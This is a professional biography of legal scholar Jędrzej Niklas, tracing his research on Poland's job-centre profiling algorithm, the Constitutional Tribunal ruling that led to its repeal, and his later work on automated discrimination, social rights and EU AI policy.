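# Jędrzej Niklas: a professional biography

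## 2011–2017: legal training and the Panoptykon Foundation

Jędrzej Niklas is a Polish legal scholar who studies how public institutions use data and algorithms, and how this affects people's rights. He is best known for his work on the scoring system that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups. He began working on it as a campaigner in Warsaw, before holding research posts in Britain and Poland and starting to teach AI ethics at Cambridge.

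Niklas took a master's degree in law in 2011 and a postgraduate course in healthcare studies at the Warsaw School of Economics in 2012, according to his staff page at Cardiff University, where he later worked. The University of Warsaw awarded him a doctorate in international law in 2017 for a thesis comparing how international human rights bodies treat the right to health. This is a social right, like the rights to social security, work and housing. Governments fulfil most social rights by providing something, which costs money, so disputes tend to be about how much a state owes and to whom.

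From 2011 to 2017 Niklas was a legal and policy specialist at the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish organisation that campaigns for digital rights. He worked on data protection, the surveillance of vulnerable groups, and automated decision-making, in which software makes or largely determines decisions about individuals.

The Panoptykon Foundation's *E-government in the welfare state* (2016) is a fair example of the work. It appeared under the foundation's name in GISWatch, a series of country reports. Niklas's GISWatch author page from those years, *Jędrzej Niklas*, lists his subjects as data protection, social rights and the digital welfare state. The 2016 report assesses two government computer systems against the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which binds Poland. The covenant lets states realise social rights gradually, as their resources allow, but gives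 them much less leeway on discrimination. The rules on who receives help must be justified, proportionate and transparent.

One of the two systems was Emp@tia, a social assistance platform that the labour ministry built between 2009 and 2014. Citizens filed only 683 applications through its portal from 2014 to 2016. Its data exchange was more successful, since applicants no longer had to go from office to office collecting certificates. But its registers held data on more than four million people, including claimants' relatives, and state auditors found that the databases had run for over a year without a legal basis. The other system was the profiling of the unemployed.

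### How the profiling worked

The fullest official account of the profiling is the judgment that later decided its future, *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018), from Poland's Constitutional Tribunal (Trybunał Konstytucyjny). Before May 2014, job centre staff chose forms of help for each person individually. The law treated most unemployed people as being in a special situation, so most could in principle get nearly anything on offer. The government thought this inefficient and outdated. Its reform divided the help into three packages, called profiles, and required job centres to assign one to every unemployed person straight after registration.

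Anyone who refused lost the status of unemployed person, for 120 days the first time and 270 days from the third refusal onward, as the government later explained to the Sejm, the lower house of parliament. They also lost the health insurance that came with that status, which mattered a good deal in a country where fewer than 17 per cent of the registered unemployed drew unemployment benefit.

Job centres sorted unemployed people using a 24-question questionnaire in Syriusz, the software that all the centres used. The software filled in the first eight answers, including age, sex, education, disability and time out of work, from the person's registration data. A clerk obtained the rest in an interview. The person could talk freely, but the clerk had to fit each reply to a fixed list of answers. Niklas pointed out in *Profiling the unemployed* that the question about what made it hard to find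 work had 22 permitted answers. The list did not include homelessness or time in prison.

Each answer was worth 0 to 8 points, and more points meant worse prospects. The first twelve questions measured "distance from the labour market", roughly the obstacles between a person and a job. The last eleven measured "readiness" to enter or return to work. Question 13, about obstacles, counted toward both measures.

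*What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person* (2020), by the sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, gives the thresholds and many of the scores. Out of a possible 155 points, up to 22 meant profile I, 23 to 59 meant profile II, and 60 or more meant profile III. These figures are enough to work out an example score for a man of 52 with little schooling who has been out of work for over two years and lives in a remote village, assuming he scores zero on everything the table leaves out.

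| Characteristic or answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 50 or over | 5 |
| Lower-secondary education or less | 8 |
| Out of work for 24 months or longer | 6 |
| Lives in a village far from the labour market | 5 |
| Thinks the job centre should find him work | 7 |
| Registered mainly to get health insurance | 4 |
| Would not register if he had insurance from another source | 4 |
| Prepared no CV or cover letter in the last month | 4 |
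| Cannot tell when he could start work | 8 |
| Would stay out of work rather than take the minimum wage | 7 |
| Wants work, apart from the income, to provide for himself or his family | 1 |
| Total | 59 |

The first four lines total 24 points, so nobody with those four characteristics could reach profile I, whatever they said in the interview. The man's 59 points put him in profile II, but a woman with the same life and answers would be in profile III, because the tool added one point for being female. The example is contrived to sit on the threshold between those two profiles. At the lower threshold, the same point would have moved a woman from profile I to profile II, which offered more support.

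The help was very unequal across the three profiles. Profile I, meant for the most employable, offered job placement, with training, vouchers or start-up money only "in justified cases". Profile II gave access to almost everything a job centre had: placement, counselling, training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs. Profile III limited people to special programmes, outsourced services, supported employment, work in social cooperatives and a scheme called Activation and Integration, which consisted largely of group counselling and workshops. They could get individual careers advice only in justified cases. Niklas gives the shares as 2 per cent in profile I, 65 per cent in profile II and 33 per cent in profile III. The one advantage of profile III was that people in it kept their health insurance without having to show that they were looking for work.

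Staff formally made the decision and could reject the computed profile if they wrote down their reasons, a safeguard the ministry relied on heavily. In the early data that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite, staff changed the result in 0.58 per cent of cases, so it is reasonable to call the system automated decision-making in practice. The rate varied between offices, however. In figures from 35 job centres that Niklas published in February 2015, staff at some centres changed profiles fairly often, while staff at others almost never did, or did so only when the unemployed person asked in writing.

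### The 2015 study and the ministry's defence

Niklas researched the system for Panoptykon with Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska of the University of Warsaw. They used statistics from 100 job centres and interviews with officials and unemployed people, according to a summary by the Panoptykon Foundation (2016). The foundation published the results in October 2015 as *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, with Katarzyna Szymielewicz of Panoptykon as third author.

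Their first finding was that neither the unemployed nor the staff who interviewed them knew which answers had determined a person's profile. Many staff treated the computer's result as final, others took it as one part of a wider diagnosis, and some adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted. In its manual, the ministry told staff to approach the unemployed with "limited trust", on the assumption that people would lie to get the profile they preferred.

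The more serious finding concerned equal treatment. Age, sex and disability all counted towards the score, and a high score could leave a person without access to help. According to the study, the system could give disadvantaged people less support, whereas giving them extra support to find work would be a legitimate form of affirmative action. Panoptykon had asked 104 randomly chosen job centres what they offered people in profile III, and 40 had started neither the Activation and Integration scheme nor any special programme. Drawing on the study, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska wrote in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018) that about a third of the unemployed had become formally excluded from most active programmes.

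This is good evidence of what job centres offered. It does not show how many people would have found work with a different profile, which the study was not designed to measure. Its legal recommendations were to put the criteria into generally binding law, remove the terms based on stereotypes, and let people appeal.

The ministry's defence survives mostly in court papers. It argued that equality means treating people alike when their situations are alike, and that it would be irrational to give an active jobseeker the same help as someone long cut off from work, because their situations differ. It said that those furthest from the labour market received the most intensive support and that no profile left anyone without help. It also said that the clerk made the final decision and that an unemployed person could always ask for a new profile. It defended keeping the scores secret by arguing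 that people who knew them would tailor their answers.

Some of this is sound. Most welfare offices sort people by need, and Niklas reported that the unemployed tried to game the system, even while the scores were secret. The claim that nobody went without help is much harder to accept, given that 40 job centres had no programme. The right to a new profile was also less certain than the ministry suggested. The Constitutional Tribunal later observed that the regulation did not make clear whether an unemployed person could start the procedure.

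### How the scoring rules came out

Panoptykon asked the ministry for the questionnaire in June 2014. The ministry sent the questions and asked the foundation not to share them, but Panoptykon published them on its website. An online newspaper, *Dziennik Internautów*, published the leaked staff manual the same year. The scores for each answer were still undisclosed, so in July 2015 Panoptykon sent the ministry a table of questions and possible answers with an empty column for the scores. It also asked for the thresholds between the profiles.

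The ministry replied that the scores were not public information, comparing them to a blank examination paper that was abstract and concerned no actual case. Panoptykon answered that the scores governed how an office dealt with citizens' cases, which the law on access to information expressly covers, and sued. On 5 April 2016 the administrative court in Warsaw found for the foundation. The Wojewódzki Sąd Administracyjny w Warszawie's *II SAB/Wa 1012/15* (2016) only required the minister to deal with the request within 14 days of receiving the final judgment, and held that the failure to do so earlier was not a gross breach of the law. The scoring rules became public after that.

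Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that the scoring was simple. It added up fixed points and used no machine learning or large data set. Civil servants had written most of the questionnaire, and a statistician had revised it slightly at the end. The two sociologists interpreted the scores as a description of the kind of unemployed person the state wanted. Someone who wanted work for personal development got 0 points, while someone who wanted it because other people expected it got 6.

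A later statistical study by Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd*, concluded that the tool failed basic methodological standards. The data on the unemployed were unreliable, and the designers had misapplied a psychometric model, misconceived the main variable and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions. This criticism goes further than the 2015 study. If it is right, publishing the rules and allowing appeals would have made the system easier to challenge, but it would still have measured employability badly. Joanna Mazur, who studies how law is turned into software, found discrepancies between the statute and the algorithm that went far beyond technical adaptation and amounted to political decisions. Niklas had similarly called for democratic control over the translation of law into code.

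### Judgment K 53/16 and the repeal

In December 2016, Adam Bodnar, then Poland's Commissioner for Human Rights (Ombudsman), challenged the rules for profiling the unemployed before the Constitutional Tribunal. His application, *Wniosek Rzecznika Praw Obywatelskich*, approves of the aim of managing help more effectively but objects that the unemployed had no adequate way to contest a profile. It also objects that parliament had left the rules, including the list of personal data that job centres could use, to a ministerial regulation, although the constitution reserves such matters for statute.

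The Panoptykon Foundation (2014) had made the second argument before the system started, writing in a January 2014 opinion on the planned regulation that a statute should set out the precise conditions for processing citizens' data. The data protection authority said much the same that April. In its later submission to the Tribunal, the authority added that consent to profiling was not meaningful, because people who refused lost their status, and that nothing in the law prevented decisions from being made by software alone. Polish law allowed such decisions only with safeguards for the person concerned, as did the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union law that began to apply in May 2018.

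By the time the case was ready, the minister was nearly alone in defending the rules on data. The Speaker of the Sejm and the Prosecutor General both accepted that the provision on which the regulation was based was unconstitutional, though they opposed the Ombudsman on the issue of appeals.

Five judges ruled unanimously on 6 June 2018. The official English text, the Constitutional Tribunal's *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), contains one defeat for the Ombudsman and one victory:

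- Article 33(2b) of the employment act, insofar as it provides no separate means of appeal against a profile, is consistent with Articles 45(1) and 78 of the constitution, which guarantee access to a court and the right to appeal against first-instance decisions.
- Article 34a(3c), which left it to the minister to determine by regulation how job centres set profiles, is inconsistent with Article 51(1) and (5) in conjunction with Article 31(3), and with Article 92(1). These articles protect personal data and govern what a statute may hand over to a regulation.

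The unconstitutional provision was to lapse twelve months after the judgment's publication. The Tribunal discontinued the rest of the case, including the challenge to the regulation. It therefore never ruled on whether the profiling was discriminatory. The Ombudsman's application had not invoked the constitution's equality clause.

On the question of appeals, the Tribunal rejected the official view that profiling was only a technical step. It held that collecting the data was technical, but turning them into points and a profile meant evaluating a person. A profile was still not an administrative decision in itself, but a condition for other decisions, which the person could contest. For example, in one case described in the judgment, a job centre refused a woman a study grant because she was in profile III. In 2016 a court in Poznań overturned the refusal and told officials to profile her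 again without relying only on the standard questionnaire.

Courts and scholars credit the challenge mainly to Panoptykon and mention Niklas less often. The Tribunal refers to the foundation as a critic and as the publisher of the questionnaire and manual, and cites Niklas for his figures from the 35 job centres. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska thank the foundation, and Niklas, Wojciech Klicki and Szymielewicz in particular, for fighting for the algorithm in court. Niklas's clearest personal contribution is the research, which consists of the figures and the 2015 study.

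After the judgment, Parliament could have kept profiling by moving the rules into the statute, but the government chose to drop the whole system. In its explanation to the Sejm, it cited both the ruling and a survey of job centres from spring 2016. Of the 327 job centres that replied, 44.6 per cent said that profiling did not help them direct assistance better, and 21.4 per cent found it hard to say. Four in five wanted the rules changed. State auditors had also reported that people misunderstood some of the questions, and that those in profile III had no real access to the programmes meant for them, partly because local councils showed no interest in running them. The auditors agreed with the foundation's critique on this point and called the exclusion discriminatory.

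The unconstitutional provision was due to lapse on 15 June 2019, so the government set the repeal for 14 June, the last day on which parliament could amend the provision. After the repeal, job centres could offer any unemployed person any form of help in the act. Draft rules for European Union funds in 2021–2027 made profiling jobseekers a condition for receiving money, but did not define "profiling". The government reasoned that the individual action plans staff already drew up for each person would satisfy the condition.

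## 2017–2019: civil society and automated discrimination, at the LSE and Leeds

In 2017 Niklas left the Panoptykon Foundation, where he had campaigned against particular systems, for a postdoctoral position at the London School of Economics (LSE) on a project called Justice, Equity and Technology. There he interviewed other campaigners across Europe about how they understood such systems and whether they thought the systems were worth their time.

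Seeta Peña Gangadharan, who co-led the project, studies technology, governance and social justice. She joined the LSE's media department in 2015 from the Open Technology Institute at New America, an American think tank, according to the Social Science Research Council. Her other project, Our Data Bodies, examines how data collection affects marginalised communities in the United States. Justice, Equity and Technology focused on European civil society, the charities, associations and campaign groups that speak for such communities. The Open Society Foundations funded the research. Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska, Niklas's co-author on the 2015 profiling study, sat on its advisory council.

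Niklas was also a fellow of the Centre for Internet and Human Rights at the European University Viadrina, on Germany's border with Poland. The centre's *About us* page describes a fellowship programme for activists, diplomats, computer scientists and others who help put academic results to practical use.

The LSE project was about automated discrimination, in which data-driven systems cause or deepen the unequal treatment of groups. Niklas and Gangadharan explained in a blog post that it can come from a system's data or its design. Their example of bad data was from the 1980s, when St George's medical school in London screened applicants with a program modelled on past selections. The program reproduced the old bias against women and people with non-European names. Design matters because someone has to decide which errors a system may make, and how many. The news organisation ProPublica found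 that a risk score in American courts wrongly marked black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The extra point that the Polish job centres' software gave women was a much simpler design choice.

European law also prohibits indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage, even if nobody intended it. But people have to suspect discrimination before they can complain about it, and many never learn that software made a decision about them.

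### Thirty interviews

In *Between Antidiscrimination and Data*, Gangadharan and Niklas (2018) reported on interviews with 30 people from 28 organisations. They started with a list of 50 organisations, compiled from lists of grant recipients and existing networks, and aimed for as much variety as possible. They also used snowballing, in which one contact leads to the next. The final sample had nine groups that speak for particular populations (such as Roma, migrants or LGBTQ people), eight general human rights organisations, seven digital and consumer rights organisations and four anti-poverty organisations. Five of the 28 were British, five were Polish and nine worked at European or international level.

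The interviews ran from August 2017 to March 2018. The four pilot interviewees did not understand or identify with the terms "algorithmic discrimination" and "data-driven discrimination", so the researchers rewrote their questions to ask first about technology, data and discrimination in general, and then about automation. For the later article, they labelled interview passages by topic and grouped the results into seven themes.

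Most interviewees had little to say about automated systems and talked instead about databases. Police in the Swedish region of Skåne had kept an electronic register of more than 4,000 people of Roma origin, about 1,000 of them children. The Swedish authorities decided to pay each person 5,000 kronor for the misuse of data, but nothing for the ethnic targeting, which the Roma considered the serious part. The organisation Civil Rights Defenders took a few pilot cases to court and won compensation. In Warsaw, the city proposed a database of homeless people in 2010 that would have held details of their illnesses and addictions. The city dropped the plan after charities found out that courts and the police would have access.

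Other groups wanted more data. More than a third of the organisations brought up "equality data", statistics that show how a minority is faring. Romania's census, for example, misses an estimated one million Roma, many of whom hide their origin for fear of discrimination, and the government uses the census to plan its budgets. One interviewee had visited special schools where about 90 per cent of the pupils were obviously Roma, but the director said the school was not allowed to count them.

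Digital rights organisations discussed mass surveillance and breaches of data protection law as harms to everyone, and seldom mentioned a particular population. One interviewee said that privacy can win support from both left and right, whereas fighting discrimination is a progressive cause, and added, "we don't feel that we have a mandate to speak out against racism". Groups working on racism, poverty or migration focused on the people they served. For instance, they cared about data sharing between Britain's health service and its Home Office because frightened migrants were avoiding doctors. One of these groups considered algorithmic discrimination a "very sublime, sophisticated" issue and had more urgent work.

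Sometimes the two camps clashed. When the British government planned to share data with energy companies to find households that could not afford heating, anti-poverty groups approved and privacy groups objected. But the camps also cooperated. In Poland, a digital rights, an LGBTQ and an anti-discrimination organisation jointly asked the data protection authority to look into the Prosecutor General's collection of data on same-sex couples.

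Gangadharan and Niklas recommended more of this, suggesting that funders could help digital rights groups take up discrimination, help anti-discrimination groups use data protection law, or do both. The LSE credits the research with inspiring the Justice, Equity and Technology Table, a network that opposes discriminatory data-driven policing. The network's members, listed in LSE's *Our Members*, include the Greek digital rights organisation Homo Digitalis, a Spanish Roma foundation and a network that documents violence at borders, which is close to the mixture the two recommended. They also suggested that data protection and anti-discrimination authorities work together. Official interest has grown since then. Werner (2026) reported in *European Guidelines Aim to Help Equality Bodies Address AI-Driven Discrimination* on new guidelines that the Council of Europe and the European Union had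 supported.

### Fraser's theory and the case for decentering technology

A year later, Gangadharan and Niklas (2019), in *Decentering technology in discourse on discrimination*, used a theory from the American philosopher Nancy Fraser to analyse the same interviews. Fraser argues that in "normal" times, people who disagree about justice still agree on what kind of question they are arguing about, such as how a state should divide wealth among its citizens. In "abnormal" times they disagree about that too. Some see injustice as mainly economic (maldistribution), others as disrespect for certain groups (misrecognition), and others as exclusion from political decisions (misrepresentation). Fraser holds that the three are connected, that none has priority, and that each can prevent participatory parity, Fraser's term for people taking part in society as equals.

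The Polish profiling involved all three, in the help it withheld, the stereotypes in its questionnaire and the secrecy of its rules.

Gangadharan and Niklas match the three forms of injustice to the "what", "who" and "how" of justice. This simplifies Fraser, for whom the "who" is mainly a question of whose claims count, for example whether a state owes justice only to its own citizens. But their argument does not depend on this simplification. They use the theory to argue that software can worsen any of these injustices but is rarely their origin. "Decentering" means starting from the people who suffer discrimination and treating the software as one technique among several.

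In the article, Gangadharan and Niklas criticise research on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, which looks for technical ways to stop models from discriminating. They object that the meaning of fairness depends on one's idea of equality, and that researchers in the field seldom state which idea they have chosen. They add that a fairer algorithm does nothing about a shrinking welfare state. They are less critical of research on data justice, which judges data systems by their effects on social justice, but think it also keeps technology at the centre.

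In their reading, the groups working on poverty, racism and migration had already decentered technology. These groups could "see through" it to the older injustice behind it, while digital rights groups had no vocabulary for discrimination. Interviewees raised maldistribution and misrecognition throughout the interviews, often together, but barely mentioned misrepresentation. The authors call this a blind spot and suggest that it may have arisen because they interviewed professional organisations and not social movements.

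### How far the interviews support the argument

The thirty interviews are good evidence of how professional campaigners talked in 2017 and early 2018, but they don't measure how common automated discrimination was. Seven organisations are also a small basis for conclusions about digital and consumer rights groups in general. Gangadharan and Niklas acknowledge that they included no groups from southern Europe but doubt that this changed the results. They also note that the interviews were ending just as the Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the misuse of social media data in elections, drew public attention to such matters.

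I find it harder to accept what the article makes of the interviewees' silence about automation.

In the 2018 report, Gangadharan and Niklas had treated this silence largely as a gap in knowledge, to be filled with training, technical staff and partnerships with journalists. In the article, they treated it as a sign of good judgment. Each interpretation may be right for different organisations, but the interviews don't show which groups had considered automation and found it secondary and which had never come across it. The pilot suggests that many had never come across it, as does the researchers' need to sometimes offer hypothetical scenarios to get a reaction.

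Researchers on technical fairness could also reasonably reply that their field routinely compares error rates between groups, as ProPublica did in the finding about black defendants that Niklas and Gangadharan themselves cite. These comparisons need data on race, sex or disability, much like the equality data that anti-discrimination groups were asking for. The field also helped show that there are many conflicting definitions of fairness. And if an office is going to use a system anyway, people are better off if someone has corrected its errors.

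Still, the Polish case supports the article's main claim. Deleting the extra point for women would have removed one inequality, but it would not have helped people in profile III whose job centre ran no programme for them. Technical work could not have fixed that, but nothing in the interviews suggests that such work does harm, and Gangadharan and Niklas end by calling for a plurality of approaches.

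### Lessons from Polish welfare systems

Niklas kept writing about Poland while at the LSE. In January 2018, five months before the Constitutional Tribunal ruled on the profiling, Niklas drew five lessons from it for public administration:

1. Turning law into code needs democratic control, because the code can create new legal norms for thousands of people. Courts, regulators or a special parliamentary commission should supervise it.
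2. People use the same technology in different ways. How automated a decision is depends on the staff as well as the designers.
3. People subject to automated decisions should have a legal right to know the logic and the data behind them, to get an explanation of the result, and to have a human intervene.
4. Courts and human rights institutions must learn to work with algorithms and share what they know. Independent bodies might have to approve some systems before an office can use them.
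5. Some decisions should not be automated at all. Governments should consider how much discretion a decision involves, the rule of law, and the possible harm to citizens and their rights.

The second lesson limits what the third can achieve, because publishing the scoring rules would not have shown whether the clerk at a particular job centre ever overrode them. The fifth lists sensible considerations but gives no way of weighing them against each other.

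In 2019 Niklas applied this thinking to three more systems. *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights*, a chapter in a GISWatch volume on AI and human rights, begins with e-WUŚ, which has checked patients' health insurance before each visit to a doctor or hospital since 2013. It combines data from the National Health Fund and the social insurance institution, and outdated or wrong records led to thousands of mistakes. The government added a safeguard that lets a patient shown as uninsured sign a statement disputing the result, see the doctor, and bring proof within two weeks.

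Niklas thought that this worked well in most cases, but less well for migrants without a national identity number or homeless people without documents. In 2018 the Polish press reported that medical staff had turned away a Romani migrant and her sick daughter. The immediate reason was an error in e-WUŚ, but Niklas also blamed the staff's hostility to Roma. The case fits the argument for decentering because the safeguard did not help a family whom the staff did not want to treat.

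The next system is used to detect benefit fraud. Officials can check the Central Base of Beneficiaries, part of the Emp@tia project, to see whether an applicant already receives the same benefit in another commune, and can query other databases about work history and tax. Niklas objected that the government had expanded these checks without public debate, and sometimes without a clear legal basis, and had treated data sharing as a purely technical matter. The evidence of harm is thin, because Niklas found no information on errors, and social workers' complaints that the system was slow and hard to use came from a web forum.

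The third case is a formula, written into law, that a state fund uses to divide money for disabled people's rehabilitation and support among local governments. It involves no automation. The formula relied on the 2011 census and administrative databases, which disability organisations and local governments said misrepresented the number of disabled people. Some areas therefore got too little, and support for disabled children suffered most. In 2018 campaigners won changes to the formula, though not to the census methods. Unlike the job centres' scores, this formula was public from the start, so campaigners could propose amendments in mathematical terms.

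Niklas concluded that privacy and data protection are too narrow a basis for criticising such systems, because they tend to miss harms to whole groups. Under a social rights approach, critics would also consider whether people helped make the policy and whether they actually receive the service. Niklas also argued that campaigners could go beyond improving algorithms and demand the abolition of specific harmful systems, giving the example of the profiling of the unemployed, which the government was by then abandoning.

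This went further than the 2015 study, which had recommended only reforms. But Niklas accepted that large welfare programmes need automation. Abolition makes more sense for some systems than for others. Job centres could go back to choosing help for each person individually, but a fund with a limited budget needs some rule for dividing it. Abolishing e-WUŚ would mean either checking insurance in another way or insuring everyone.

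### Diversity data in the games industry

In 2019 Niklas moved to the University of Leeds as a Creative Economy Engagement Fellow. The Arts and Humanities Research Council funded his project, "What constitutes 'good data' in the creative economy?" According to Cardiff University, he studied how the games industry handles data on diversity. The subject was new for him, but it raised the same question of how to count minorities without exposing them as the interviews about equality data had.

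The same council funded a survey of the industry by the universities of Sheffield and Leeds and the trade body Ukie. In *UK Games Industry Census 2020*, Taylor (2020) explained that official labour statistics were poorly suited to games, so there were no reliable figures on the workforce. The survey drew 3,208 responses in September and October 2019, about a fifth of the workforce. It found that 28 per cent of workers were women and 10 per cent were Black, Asian or minority ethnic, with fewer Black, Asian and minority ethnic workers in senior posts.

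Participation was voluntary, and the answers were self-reported. Taylor merged some small categories because a table cell with only a few people in it could identify them. This protected respondents but lost detail about the smallest minorities. Recruitment probably missed many freelancers, and London was overrepresented, though weighting the results for region and company size made no major difference. Taylor, a sociologist at Sheffield, wrote the report and thanked Niklas and Helen Thornham of Leeds for their support, so the census is better evidence of the setting in which Niklas worked that year than of his own findings.

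## 2020 onwards: the Data Justice Lab and EU policy on AI

In February 2020 Niklas joined the Data Justice Lab, a research group in Cardiff University's school of journalism. The lab studies datafication, which turns people, activities or places into data that institutions act on, and its effects on social justice. Lina Dencik, who directed the lab with Arne Hintz and Joanna Redden, also led DATAJUSTICE, the project that employed Niklas.

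The European Research Council funded DATAJUSTICE to explore what social justice means when institutions rely on data. Niklas's research there was about the state's use of new digital technologies, according to Cardiff University. He still listed Cardiff as an affiliation in September 2021.

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Governing data and artificial intelligence for all* (2022) describes the goals of data justice as equity, the recognition and representation of plural interests, and the creation and preservation of public goods. Much of this is close to Fraser's theory, which Niklas had used with Gangadharan. Their complaint that such research was too focused on technology applies less to Niklas's work at Cardiff, which was mostly about law and policy.

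### Three works from 2020

Niklas was the sole author of a chapter on welfare technologies in *The Cambridge Handbook of the Law of Algorithms*. The chapter's main claim is that human rights, including social rights, should guide how governments design and assess these technologies.

In "Vulnerable data subjects", Niklas and the legal scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri called for interpreting data protection law with people's vulnerability in mind. The GDPR mentions vulnerable people, children in particular, but does not define who counts as vulnerable. Malgieri and Niklas preferred to think of vulnerability as having layers, so that a person may be vulnerable in one situation and not in another. For example, an adult who can normally refuse to hand over personal data could hardly refuse at a Polish job centre.

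Niklas organised a session called "When not to design, build, or deploy" with Solon Barocas, Asia Biega, Benjamin Fish and Luke Stark at the 2020 conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Its premise was that people who try to make systems fairer should also discuss when to reject a system. Gangadharan and Niklas had criticised the conference's research community a year earlier.

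### Social rights in the consultation on AI

In *What rights matter?*, Niklas and Dencik (2021) examined what people asked for when the European Union began planning a law on AI. In February 2020, the European Commission had published a White Paper, a document of policy ideas that comes before a draft law. The White Paper mentioned social rights once, as something AI could support, and treated discrimination mainly as a problem of biased data and system design.

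The Commission received 1,215 responses by June. Niklas and Dencik searched the answers to its online questionnaire for key terms, with these results:

| Term | Times it appears |
|---|---|
| Fundamental rights | 249 |
| Privacy | 226 |
| Human rights | 217 |
| Discrimination | 196 |
| Healthcare | 129 |
| Education | 108 |
| Workers | 49 |
| Housing | 8 |
| Labour rights or workers' rights | 2 |
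| Social rights, social and economic rights or welfare rights | 1 |
| Social security or social protection | 1 |

The counts are crude, and Niklas and Dencik suspected that many mentions of healthcare and education were about medical innovation and digital skills. They also acknowledged that the questionnaire influenced the answers. It listed breaches of fundamental rights and discriminatory outcomes as preset concerns and included one question about workers' rights, but did not explicitly mention social rights.

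Niklas and Dencik's close reading of longer submissions is better evidence. It covered 74 organisations: 15 companies, 15 research organisations, 12 NGOs, 12 business associations, ten trade unions and ten public authorities. They added four opinions from European agencies. Only 15 submissions referred explicitly to social rights, while more than 40 mentioned data protection and non-discrimination. The share referring to social rights was probably lower in the whole consultation, because Niklas and Dencik had used a keyword search to find relevant organisations and had included ten of the 22 trade unions that responded, which tilted the sample towards social rights.

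Several of the 15 treated social rights only as a matter of discrimination. A public health organisation, for instance, warned that automated decisions could worsen existing health inequalities and exclusion. The ten trade unions went further. They all worried about the surveillance of workers, and some wanted to negotiate with employers over algorithms or create a European fund for workers and regions harmed by AI.

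Respondents mostly expected AI to help public services, and only six submissions connected its use there with rights. The same public health organisation suggested linking administrative records on homeless people to study how they used services. Charities in Warsaw had resisted a database of homeless people because they worried about who would get access to it. Some submissions were more critical. A Dutch group of jurists warned that automatically "optimising" waiting times for treatment could endanger patients' rights to health and life. A Swedish trade union confederation asked what would happen to the values built into welfare systems once their processes were automated.

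Niklas and Dencik attributed the neglect of social rights partly to the EU's history as a common market that added social policy slowly and unevenly. They also argued that technology policy concentrates on managing risks and funding innovation, which leaves little room for questions such as whether public services can survive. They cited the earlier interviews with civil society groups as evidence that technology policy attracts organisations that know more about technology than about welfare.

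Some of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. Member states largely decide which benefits to pay and to whom, so a group that wanted better unemployment benefits had little reason to say so in a consultation on AI. Niklas and Dencik were aware of the EU's awkward relationship with social rights, but responses to a consultation about a law that could do little for those rights are weak evidence of how much the respondents valued them. The responses are stronger evidence for the narrower claim that the debate would produce a law about something other than social rights.

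### A welfare algorithm from three points of view

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal illustrates what social rights add. Deman (2026) recounts in *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, a student law paper, that the Dutch tax authorities introduced a self-learning system in 2013 to detect errors and fraud in benefit applications. The system gave higher risk scores to people without Dutch nationality. The authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and made them repay large sums. Some families fell into poverty, and some parents lost custody of their children.

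A critic concerned with privacy would rightly object to the use of nationality and to the secrecy that kept families from understanding the decisions. A critic concerned with bias would rightly compare how often the system wrongly flagged Dutch and foreign applicants. But even if the authorities had removed nationality, explained every score and made mistakes equally often for both groups, they could still have accused just as many innocent families and ruined them with demands for repayment.

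Someone who started from the right to social security would look at those demands and ask whether families received the support the law promised them, and whether an office should be able to reclaim money from a poor household before proving fraud. Those questions are about benefit rules and budgets, and correcting the software does not answer them.

However, this approach gives less exact guidance. An engineer can measure a gap in error rates and try to close it, but the right to social security does not determine how many wrongful investigations are acceptable to catch one fraud. Niklas and Dencik themselves doubted that a language of rights could capture every structural problem, such as who controls public money and infrastructure.

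### Discrimination as a risk to manage

In *Data justice in the “twin objective” of market and risk* (2024), Niklas and Dencik turned to discrimination, which had received far more attention than social rights in the consultation. They studied EU policy documents and public consultations from 2017 to 2023. The "twin objective" is the EU's aim of promoting AI use while dealing with its risks.

Niklas and Dencik found that discrimination had moved from the margins of the debate to the mainstream, but that policymakers understood it as an inevitable risk of AI that depended on the situation and on technical features. Policymakers assumed that procedures could assess and manage this risk, and that a market for trustworthy AI would support those procedures. Niklas and Dencik considered this an important response to some criticism of AI, but argued that it could also contain and neutralise criticism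 in the interest of the market.

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, shows how this works in law. Suppose a company wants to sell AI software that assesses claims for public benefits:

1. The Act classes this use as high-risk. A company can avoid most of the duties for some listed uses by documenting that its system poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people.
2. The company must identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, take measures against them and keep records. It must also examine its data for bias.
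3. The company normally checks its own compliance. If it follows the EU's harmonised technical standards, the law presumes that it meets the corresponding requirements.
4. The company can then sell the software throughout the EU, and member states have very little room to impose further duties on it.

Discrimination thus becomes one of the defects that a manufacturer must check for before putting a product on the market. Equinet's *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), a guide for public equality bodies, describes self-assessment as weaker than assessment by a third party or regulator. Deman also concluded that the Act is essentially product-safety law. It regulates bias as a technical problem, while courts must still decide under older laws whether someone was discriminated against.

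Some of the agreement comes from people who already knew each other. EDRi, a European network of digital rights organisations, criticised policymakers in *Beyond Debiasing* (2021) for relying on technical corrections that AI companies would control. The acknowledgements thank Dencik and Gangadharan. Deman's legal analysis is more independent support for the claim about how the EU defines discrimination. Policy documents cannot establish whether this definition neutralises criticism, because they cannot show what critics would have achieved without it.

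### The AI Act as adopted

Social rights are more prominent in the Act than in the White Paper. The high-risk list covers AI that public authorities use to decide on eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. An association of French social security institutions had asked in the consultation for all of social security to count as high-risk. The preamble to the Act names the right to social protection among the rights that such systems may infringe but, in keeping with the twin objective, adds that the rules should not hamper innovation in public administration. The Act does not include the ban that the digital rights organisation Access Now had wanted on using AI alone to determine access to essential public services.

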